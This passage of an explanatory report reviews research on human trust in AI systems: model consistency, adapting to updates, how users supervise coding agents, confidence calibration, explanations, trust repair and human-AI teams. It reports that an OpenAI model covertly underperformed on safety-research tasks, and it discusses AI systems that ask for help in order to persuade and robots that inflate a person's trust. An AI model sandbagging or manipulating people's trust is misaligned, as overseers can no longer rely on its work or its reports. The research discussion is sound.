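If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes are concentrated on particular questions, which a model may get wrong on every try. But a mistake on one question is only weak evidence that the model will fail variants of it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right in 80.5% of the four-question groups, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. In most groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistakes, they were all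 on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times.

This makes it hard to generalize even between tasks that look nearly identical. A user who sees a model miscount the mugs in one picture may conclude that it can't count objects, even though it would count them correctly in the next three. After seeing three correct counts, another user may not check the fourth picture, which the model could get wrong every time.

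Across broader categories, the models' strengths were roughly the reverse of people's. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning questions (76% and 77% correct) and best on image questions (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while object counting was one of the easiest categories for people and one of the hardest for models.

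The researchers' method of choosing questions may exaggerate this reversal. They included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once. In categories where models rarely fail, the researchers may have had to write trickier questions, which people would also find harder. The percentages for people and models also come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

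The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less consistent than people. No person answered the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. On the original questions, individual people were right 91% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try.

### When a long record goes out of date

A user who has worked out what an AI is good at may have to start again when the developer releases a new version. The counting rule from the section on human teams and the Beta model both adapt slowly to such a change because they weight old and recent results equally.

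Suppose a user has seen an AI get 140 of 200 tasks right. Under the counting rule, they estimate its accuracy at 141/202, or 70%. An update then raises its true accuracy to 95%. After 20 more tasks, 19 of them correct, the user's estimate is only 160/222, or 72%. If the AI keeps succeeding at the new rate, the estimate reaches 90% only 816 tasks after the update. A new colleague who saw only the first 20 tasks after the update would estimate 20/22, or 91%, which is much closer to the true accuracy.

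The user can fix this by discounting old results. Before adding each new result, they multiply the totals of successes and failures by a number below 1, such as 0.95. The latest result then has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and the one before that 0.95², or about 0.90. A result from 20 tasks ago has a weight of 0.36. However long the record, the weights never add up to more than

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

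so the user's effective memory is about 20 tasks. With this factor, the estimate passes 90% after 32 tasks instead of 816.

The disadvantage is that the estimate keeps moving even when the AI doesn't change. A single failure lowers an estimate of 70% by 3.5 points, about ten times as much as it would under the counting rule after 200 tasks. The next table shows the trade-off for different factors. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) after 200 tasks with an AI whose success rate stays at 70%.

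| Factor per task | Tasks to reach 90% after the update | Typical error without an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 816 | 3 points |
| 0.99 | About 150 | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 32 | 7 points |
| 0.80 | 8 | 15 points |

The best factor depends on how often the AI changes and how often the user sees each kind of task. With a factor of 0.95, someone who asks an AI to check a contract once a month would take 32 months to adjust, and the developer may have released several more versions by then.

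If users know when an update happened, they can do better by discounting all earlier results once, at that point. The user in the example could keep the old estimate of 70% but give it only as much weight as ten tasks. A prior opinion plays the same role in the Bayesian benchmark that Biswas and colleagues used. After 19 successes in 20 new tasks, the estimate would be (7 + 19) / 30, or 87%. The user can give every new task full weight, so the estimate becomes steadier as the record grows.

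### Updates that improve the AI and hurt the team

In that example, the AI got better and the user was slow to notice, so the team missed some of the benefit. Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version can also make the team perform worse than before, if it makes mistakes on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose an AI is right on 98% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and the two are equally common. Its user, who gets 90% of both right, has learned to accept its answers on routine cases and do the unusual ones by hand. The team gets (98 + 90) / 2 = 94% right. An update changes the AI's accuracy to 86% on routine cases and 100% on unusual ones, which raises its average from 79% to 93%. If the user carries on as before, the team's accuracy falls to (86 + 90) / 2 = 88%. If the user learns the new pattern, does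 the routine cases by hand and accepts the AI's answers on the unusual ones, it rises to (90 + 100) / 2 = 95%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore suggested measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks. They proposed penalizing new mistakes during training, which makes updates more compatible but can reduce accuracy somewhat. This tradeoff is most worthwhile when users would otherwise take a long time to learn where they should no longer trust the AI.

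Recent models also improve unevenly between versions. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, the share of groups that Anthropic's Claude Fable got completely right rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. It rose from 33% to 74% on spatial questions, but only from 81.5% to 83.3% on reasoning and language. A user who had learned not to give version 5.1 spatial tasks would underuse version 5.2. The newer version may also get some questions wrong that the older one got right, which these averages would not show.

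Even a change of settings can reverse an AI's strengths. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to do a high amount of reasoning before answering, it got 97.5% of the mathematical groups and 69.9% of the visual groups completely right. On the low setting, it got 55.1% and 66.8%, respectively. A user who learned on the high setting that the model was better at mathematics than at images would be wrong on the low setting.

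### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Programmers have to deal with all of this when they use coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise one such agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

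Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. In its account, new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and such a change would be a sensible response to growing evidence of the agent's competence, but the figures could have other causes.

The agent may have improved. All the users in this comparison signed up after September 19, 2025, so those with hundreds of sessions had often reached that number months later, possibly with a newer model. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct, without getting better at noticing mistakes. Anthropic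 argues that better models can't fully explain the growing autonomy, because the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 rather than jumping with each release. Product improvements and more ambitious tasks are among the other possible explanations.

The experienced users may also have trusted the agent more from the start. People who distrusted it were probably less likely to reach 750 sessions. If they dropped out, average trust would rise with experience even if nobody changed their mind.

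Users may also have stopped paying attention out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

An experiment described in the same announcement gives better evidence of habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who click through requests quickly may also reach 50 sooner, which would explain some of the decline. Even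 so, such low rates are hard to explain as careful judgment of the agent's competence.

The interruption rate can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 100 out of 1,000 turns, and two users each interrupt 90 turns. The first interrupts 70 of the turns that are going wrong and 20 of the others. The second interrupts 9 that are going wrong and 81 of the others, as we'd expect from someone interrupting at random. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but only the first can tell good work from bad. In Anthropic's data, people interrupted for many reasons besides mistakes. About 32% of interruptions were to give missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

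Researchers would have to record both whether each action was right and whether the user checked it to measure calibration. They could separate the effect of experience from that of better models by giving new and experienced users the same version of the agent and the same tasks. They could detect habit by planting mistakes at random points, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Usage has been harder to compare over time since August 14, 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions for individual and team subscribers. In these sessions, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users approve far fewer actions themselves. A user who keeps the default may look more trusting in the data even though their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

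## What AI systems tell people about their own competence

Programmers could supervise a autonomous coding agent more easily if it flagged the actions it was most likely to get wrong. Many AI systems give users some information of this kind. They may report their confidence in an answer, explain it, or warn about their limits, and they may respond to a mistake with an apology or a promise. All of these can change how much people trust an AI without making that trust match its competence any better.

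### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Its metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. This is the counterpart of resolution in a person's trust.

An AI can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose two AIs each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. The second reports 99% confidence in each right answer and 90% in each wrong one. It is far too confident, since none of its 90% answers are right, but a user who has noticed the pattern can find every mistake.

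A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first AI has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second has an AUC of 1. Developers can often fix an AI's calibration after training by rescaling its scores. But rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, so better sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training.

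In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much sensitivity matters to the person using the AI. They showed 110 people three-second animations of colored dots and asked which of four colors was most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one. Their initial answers were right 55% of the time.

A person who wants to be right as often as possible should take the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than their own. If the AI's confidence has no sensitivity and the person is equally sure of every answer, the best they can do is always follow whichever of the two is more accurate. If its sensitivity is perfect, they can take all of the AI's right answers and use their own for the rest. Assuming that their errors are independent, their accuracy is then

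a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. For an AI that is right 66% of the time and a person who is right 55% of the time, this is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or 85%. Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for the cases in between. The table applies it to a person who is right 55% of the time and compares the result with what participants achieved.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Final accuracy predicted by the formula | Participants' final accuracy |
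|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants were on their own, but it helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time. Participants came fairly close to the predictions, so they could use good confidence scores. But each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the researchers generated the scores artificially. Sensitivity matters less when the user knows very little, because someone who can only guess should follow the AI whatever its confidence.

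### How people judge an AI's confidence

Users of language models usually see text without a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users miss as a result. They took a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers. Participants saw the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The study compared the two using AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). For three older models, the internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60.

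Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers wanted an even spread of high and low confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. People used to seeing models do better would have expected more. But the difference in AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

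In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more confidence. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the models' default explanations.

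Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Apparently they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked a colleague.

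When an AI expresses no confidence, people infer its confidence from other signs. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how they do this. In the first, participants watched a person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the robot was no faster or more accurate than the person. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100, compared with 46 for the person. The difference was between 4 and 12 points in four experiments, including one about the populations of countries. There was no overall difference when the task was to recognize emotions in faces.

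One cause is what people already believe about a machine's accuracy. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped showing whether the choices were right. Participants rated the first algorithm as almost 4 points more confident, even though the two now behaved identically. This shows that beliefs about accuracy can affect how confident a machine seems, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between people and machines those beliefs explain.

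Participants also took quick choices as a sign of confidence. That makes sense for people, who tend to answer faster when they find a question easy, but the speed of a chatbot's reply may depend more on how busy its servers are.

Colombatto and Fleming found that participants were more willing to change their answers on an algorithm's advice than on a person's. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found no significant difference of this kind. They asked 295 people whether 80 photographs of faces were real or synthetic, and gave them predictions from either an AI or other people. The predictions were right half the time and came with no stated confidence. Participants agreed with about 30 of the 40 correct predictions and 17 of the 40 incorrect ones. The researchers concluded that people used the guidance strategically.

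The numbers don't support that conclusion. According to the baseline the researchers used, people without guidance judge such faces correctly about 67% of the time, so they would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the incorrect ones without seeing them. Guidance raised agreement by about four faces in each case, so participants seem to have followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong.

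According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the confidence an AI expresses. For overconfident people, this improves calibration if the AI is less confident than they are and worsens it if the AI is more confident.

A confidence score of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing the AI's sensitivity, meaning how well its scores have separated right from wrong answers in the past. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, therefore argue that an AI should report its long-run sensitivity as well as its confidence in each answer. They suggest displaying sensitivity on a thermometer-like scale, or spending five to ten minutes showing users one AI with high sensitivity and another with low sensitivity. They have not tested these proposals.

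One advantage of their idea is that users wouldn't have to rely on the AI's own account of its sensitivity, because anyone with a log of its confidence scores and results can calculate it. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that a separate monitoring system could do this. But the log has to cover the kind of work the AI will be used for, since high sensitivity on medical images doesn't guarantee that the same model's confidence will be informative about contracts.

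### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can learn to correct for an AI's poor calibration if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 rounds in which they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The task again involved colored dots, but the researchers secretly made the numbers of dots equal, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was roughly appropriate, too high, too low, or reversed (higher when it was wrong).

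| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The researchers modeled this learning with the log-odds of a probability p, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. In the model, a person converts the confidence that the AI reports into an estimate of its accuracy:

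log-odds of estimated accuracy = b + w × log-odds of reported confidence

b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how much they weigh the AI's confidence. After each answer, the model calculates the person's error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) minus their estimate. It then changes b by a learning rate times the error, and w by a learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the reported confidence.

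On average, participants started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, so when the AI reported 90% confidence, they expected it to be right 89% of the time. If the AI is then wrong and both learning rates are 0.18, b falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and the next time it reports 90% confidence, they expect it to be right only 76% of the time. The same mistake raises their estimate for a report of 10% confidence from 29% to 43%, because they have learned that the AI's reported confidence is less informative than they thought.

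After enough such surprises, w becomes negative, and the person begins to treat high confidence as a warning. Many participants in the reversed group never learned to do this. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. Their average w ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence instead of reversing it. A complete reversal may be rare in practice, but Colombatto and Fleming cite research in which some models became more confident as tasks got harder.

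The other three results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favorable. An ideal observer who knew the AI's pattern could have judged 97% of its answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. With an AUC of 0.75, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured in real models, even an ideal observer would be right only about 68% of the time. Each result would then provide less evidence about the pattern, so people would probably need many more trials to learn it. In most jobs, feedback would also come late or never.

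### Explanations and stated limits

Explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only if the explanations for wrong answers are less convincing. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 right ones and 24 wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, so an answer with a convincing explanation has a 63/87, or 72%, chance of being right, barely above the original 70%. If a second AI were equally accurate but gave convincing explanations for only 20% of its wrong answers, that chance would be 63/69, or 91%. A user who treats the first AI's convincing explanations as if they came from the second will trust its answers far too much.

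Language models are good at writing plausible explanations for wrong answers. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions and then explain each answer, so it wrote arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could not easily spot a bad argument. People with more expertise might get more out of an explanation.

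Developers can also warn people about a model's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the result, and a reliability score, which showed how much the picture resembled those the AI had learned from.

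Each of the five groups got a different introduction to the system. One saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The last group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's result, even though the lesion was the same.

Only this warning reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. It did not reliably affect how well calibrated their trust in the whole system was. The set of 15 cases participants saw mattered much more than the introduction they got. This would be expected if people gave similar ratings whatever they saw, because the gap between their ratings and the AI's performance would then depend mostly on how well the AI did on their cases.

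Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants didn't have the true diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In the dots experiment, the people who learned to correct an AI's confidence found out after every trial whether the AI was right.

A general warning that an AI is fragile can also lower trust in both its right and wrong answers. To improve resolution, people need a way to tell when the warning applies. The reliability score could in principle have shown this, but it sometimes conflicted with the other information. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the highlighted area overlapped 90% with an expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11. A layperson would have had trouble knowing which to believe.

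### When an AI asks for help

An AI can also act on its confidence by asking a person to take over when it is unsure. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that did this. Both correctly labeled 80% of pictures of things such as cats, ships and airplanes. One based its confidence on the probability it had assigned to its label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

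Participants saw 50 pictures with each classifier. They had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label themselves, and lost points if they let the classifier mislabel a picture or took over when it would have been right. After each picture, they saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their overall trust in the classifier. Trust was 34% higher for the classifier with the better self-assessment in one round of the experiment and 52% higher in another, or about 40% overall. In the first round, the team labeled 95% of the pictures correctly with this classifier and 90% with the other.

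Participants trusted the two classifiers very differently, even though both were 80% accurate. Their choices in the first round are good evidence that better self-assessment calibrated their trust rather than simply increasing it. Each classifier was wrong on about 10 of the 50 pictures. With the better self-assessment, participants took over on 76% of the pictures the classifier had wrong and 10% of those it had right. With the other classifier, they took over on about 53% and 23%. If better self-assessment had simply increased trust, participants should have taken over less often in both cases, but they took over more often when the classifier was wrong.

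The higher trust ratings are harder to interpret. If participants were rating how often the classifier's labels were right, they should have given both classifiers the same score. But a classifier that asks for help at the right moments is more useful than an equally accurate one that doesn't, because a person can leave more of its work unchecked, so more trust may be justified. Warmsley and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with any measure of how much trust each classifier deserved. They regard the increase as a byproduct of calibration and warn that simply inflating trust could lead people to rely on the machine too much in later tasks.

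The system also had features that could help it persuade people. In the first round, it raised or lowered its threshold for asking depending on whether participants helped. In the second, a network decided when to ask by predicting whether the person would help, based partly on how much they seemed to trust the classifier. Asking when someone is likely to agree is different from asking when the machine needs help, although the two probably often coincided here, since participants could see what was in the pictures. An experiment could separate calibration from persuasion by having both classifiers stop asking for help partway through. Participants who still trusted the first classifier more, and checked its labels less, would then be making a mistake.

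The study had only 16 participants, eight in each round. All were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that built the system, and all had experience with AI. They could also recognize a cat or a ship without help. An AI's self-assessment would be more valuable in work that people can't check at a glance, but mistakes in the self-assessment would also be harder to notice.

An AI may also work below its ability without telling anyone. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that an AI has done its best.

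### Responses to a mistake

After people notice a mistake, an AI's response can affect how much trust it loses. Research on this "trust repair" often compares four responses. A warehouse robot that brings the wrong box, for example, could apologize, deny responsibility (perhaps by blaming whoever labeled the box), explain that its camera works badly in one dim aisle, or promise to do better.

These responses differ in how much they reveal about the robot's competence. If the explanation is true, coworkers can check the boxes from the dim aisle and keep trusting the robot elsewhere. A true denial is also informative, because a robot that correctly read a mislabeled box has not shown a lack of skill. A promise is useful if something has changed, such as the camera. An apology shows that the system has registered the mistake, but gives little indication of whether the next box will be right.

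In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had participants work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded to them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective.

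Participants' ratings of the robot's ability and integrity did not fully recover. Full recovery would have suggested poorly calibrated trust, because a robot that keeps making mistakes is less competent than people thought before the first one, and no apology changes that. The incomplete recovery in integrity ratings also makes sense, at least for promises, because a robot that promises to do better and then makes another mistake has shown that its promises are unreliable. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants ended up trusting the robot too much or too little, given its record.

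Trust repair begins only after something has gone wrong, and failures usually reduce trust more than successes increase it. Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams in dangerous settings, such as search and rescue, should keep trust sufficient throughout a mission rather than wait to repair it. They call this "trust satisficing", where to satisfice means to settle for what is good enough. They say a person's trust can change even when the robot makes no mistakes, for example because it moves farther away or the person loses track of what it is doing. The amount of trust required also changes with the task. A firefighter may be happy to let a robot search an empty building but not to let it decide whether to abandon the search and help a civilian.

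Webb and Hunt propose that the system repeatedly estimate trust during the mission, compare it with what the situation requires, and respond to any mismatch. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining a decision. If the robot's abilities are a poor match for the task, the system should lower people's trust. It can also reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control over the robot. The team would agree before the mission on when this should happen, and a person would make any choice between searching and helping a civilian.

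Sufficient trust is not necessarily calibrated trust, because it depends on what the mission needs rather than on what the robot can do reliably. If a robot can't search a smoke-filled building reliably, raising a firefighter's trust until they are willing to send it in would be overtrust. The other two options suit that case better. "Trust priming", which Webb and Hunt recommend before a mission, carries a similar risk. It includes training people on what a robot can do and where it may fail, which should improve calibration. But Webb and Hunt also cite an experiment in which what people learned about a chatbot beforehand affected how trustworthy it seemed, so priming could just as easily create unwarranted trust.

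Webb and Hunt propose a framework but do not report a test of the whole loop. It would depend on estimating trust during a mission from signs such as where people look or how closely their movements match the robot's. If those estimates are wrong, the robot might try to increase the trust of someone who has good reason to distrust it. Teams could start by agreeing in advance that a person will make certain decisions, since that part of the proposal doesn't require measuring anyone's trust.

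## Whether calibrated trust improves the team's results

Managing people's trust in an AI is worthwhile only if it improves the team's work. A person who trusts an AI as much as its record warrants will usually do better than one who ignores it. But for the team to do better than the AI alone, the person also has to know when to overrule it, and people in experiments have often been poor at this.

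### The decision rule

A person should rely on the AI in any case where it is more likely than they are to be right, judging this from the AI's stated confidence and any other sign of who is right. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 80 right and the person gets 75 right, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong.

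| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 5 |

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions. They agree on 65, and the AI is right on 20 of the 35 where they disagree. A person who knows only that the AI is more accurate should accept its answer every time, and the team then gets 80% right. Someone who ignored the AI would get 75%, so correct average trust adds five percentage points. Perfect resolution, meaning the ability to tell who is right in each disagreement, would add another 15 points and bring the team to 95%.

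The possible gain is smaller if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same questions. If the person is wrong whenever the AI is, even a team that always picked the better of the two answers would be right only 80% of the time.

Overruling the AI improves the team's results only if the person is right more than half the times they do it. If they overrule it ten times and are right seven times, the team gets 84% of cases right. If they choose at random which ten disagreements to overrule, they will be right about four times, and the team will get about 79% right.

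Nobody can choose perfectly, so a fairer standard is the best result someone could get with the information they have. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this standard to separate two kinds of loss. Suppose the questions are about photographs, and the photograph is blurred in 15 of the 35 disagreements. The person is right in 11 of these, while the AI is right in 16 of the 20 disagreements over sharp photographs. The person does best by trusting their own answer on blurred photographs and the AI's on sharp ones, which gets 60 + 11 + 16 = 87% right.

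A user who always accepts the AI's answer gets 80%, seven points below the best strategy. Guo and colleagues would call this gap reliance loss, because the user accepts the AI's answer too often. A second user accepts it in 20 of the 35 disagreements, as often as the best strategy does, but chooses which 20 at random. This user relies on the AI the right amount but gets only about 78%, less than the first user. The nine-point gap from the best strategy is discrimination loss.

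This distinction also helps explain a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet several studies of such teams traced most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad makes both mistakes. The second user, for example, rejects right advice and accepts wrong advice about nine times each.

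### Disagreements in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of the rule about overruling. It applies to teams that never change an answer on which the person and the AI agree. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, such a team beats both if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI.

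They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts they report. "Kept own answer" is the share of disagreements in which clinicians did not switch to the AI's answer, and the last column shows how often they were right to keep their own.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer | Right when they kept it |
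|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

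The knee-scan results closely match the example with yes-or-no questions. Either the radiologists or the AI gave the right answer in 95% of cases, so choosing well between them could have improved accuracy considerably. But the radiologists kept their own answer in most disagreements, and when they did, they were wrong slightly more often than right. Their final answers were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's.

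The teams beat both members only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures in the other four to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it. The counts don't fit that explanation well, because clinicians in all four studies kept their own answer in at least two thirds of disagreements. They overruled the AI often, but not accurately. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including these four. If its mistakes didn't resemble those of a real system, experience with real systems would have done little to help clinicians spot them.

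### Averaging and other ways of using advice

People also lean toward their own judgment when they estimate quantities. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 89 people estimated what percentage of a rectangle's pixels were blue, saw a computer's recommendation on most trials, gave a second estimate, and then learned the true percentage. Over the 105 trials, the recommendations were very accurate at first, then poor, then very accurate again.

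| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Average error of second estimate | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

The weight of advice, which is 1 when people adopt a recommendation completely, fell when the advice got worse, so people were learning from the advice's track record. But in the first phase, they could have halved their error by adopting every recommendation.

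Love and colleagues also tested whether people gave different weight to recommendations far from their own first estimate. A distant recommendation might make people doubt themselves and move proportionally further toward it, or doubt the computer and move proportionally less. Simple averaging, which means moving roughly the same fraction of the way toward the recommendation whatever the distance, best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. Only 36 people were averagers in both phases, so averaging isn't a fixed trait. Four people consistently doubted themselves more when the advice was distant, and nobody consistently doubted the computer more.

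Averaging helps when people estimate quantities. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel, which is probably why people's second estimates improved slightly even when the advice was worse than their own guess. But someone who always moves the same fraction of the way toward the advice ignores differences between cases. People also can't average a yes and a no, so in a diagnosis they have to choose one.

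The last phase shows how lost trust can hurt results. The advice was as good as in the first phase, but people gave it less weight. Their second estimates were worse than in the first phase, even though their first estimates had improved with practice.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much accuracy people lose by combining advice badly with their own judgment. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the judgment and confidence of an openly artificial adviser before making a final decision. A judgment counted as accurate if it was within ten degrees of the true direction. The researchers compared participants' final decisions with those of a statistical model that made the best use of everything participants had seen, including the results of earlier trials.

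In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% on average across seven advisers. With an adviser designed to be 20 points more accurate than they were, people gained 16 points but remained about 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the model. Copying the adviser every time would have closed about half of the gap to the model. To close the other half, people would have had to use the information in each case.

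The researchers then told a second group how accurate they and each adviser were, and how well each party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Even with this information, participants gave their own judgment too much weight and used what they knew inconsistently from one trial to the next. Some researchers attribute the equality bias in pairs of people to a wish to avoid conflict. Participants in this study had no human partner, so at least some of the difficulty in using a better partner's advice is not social.
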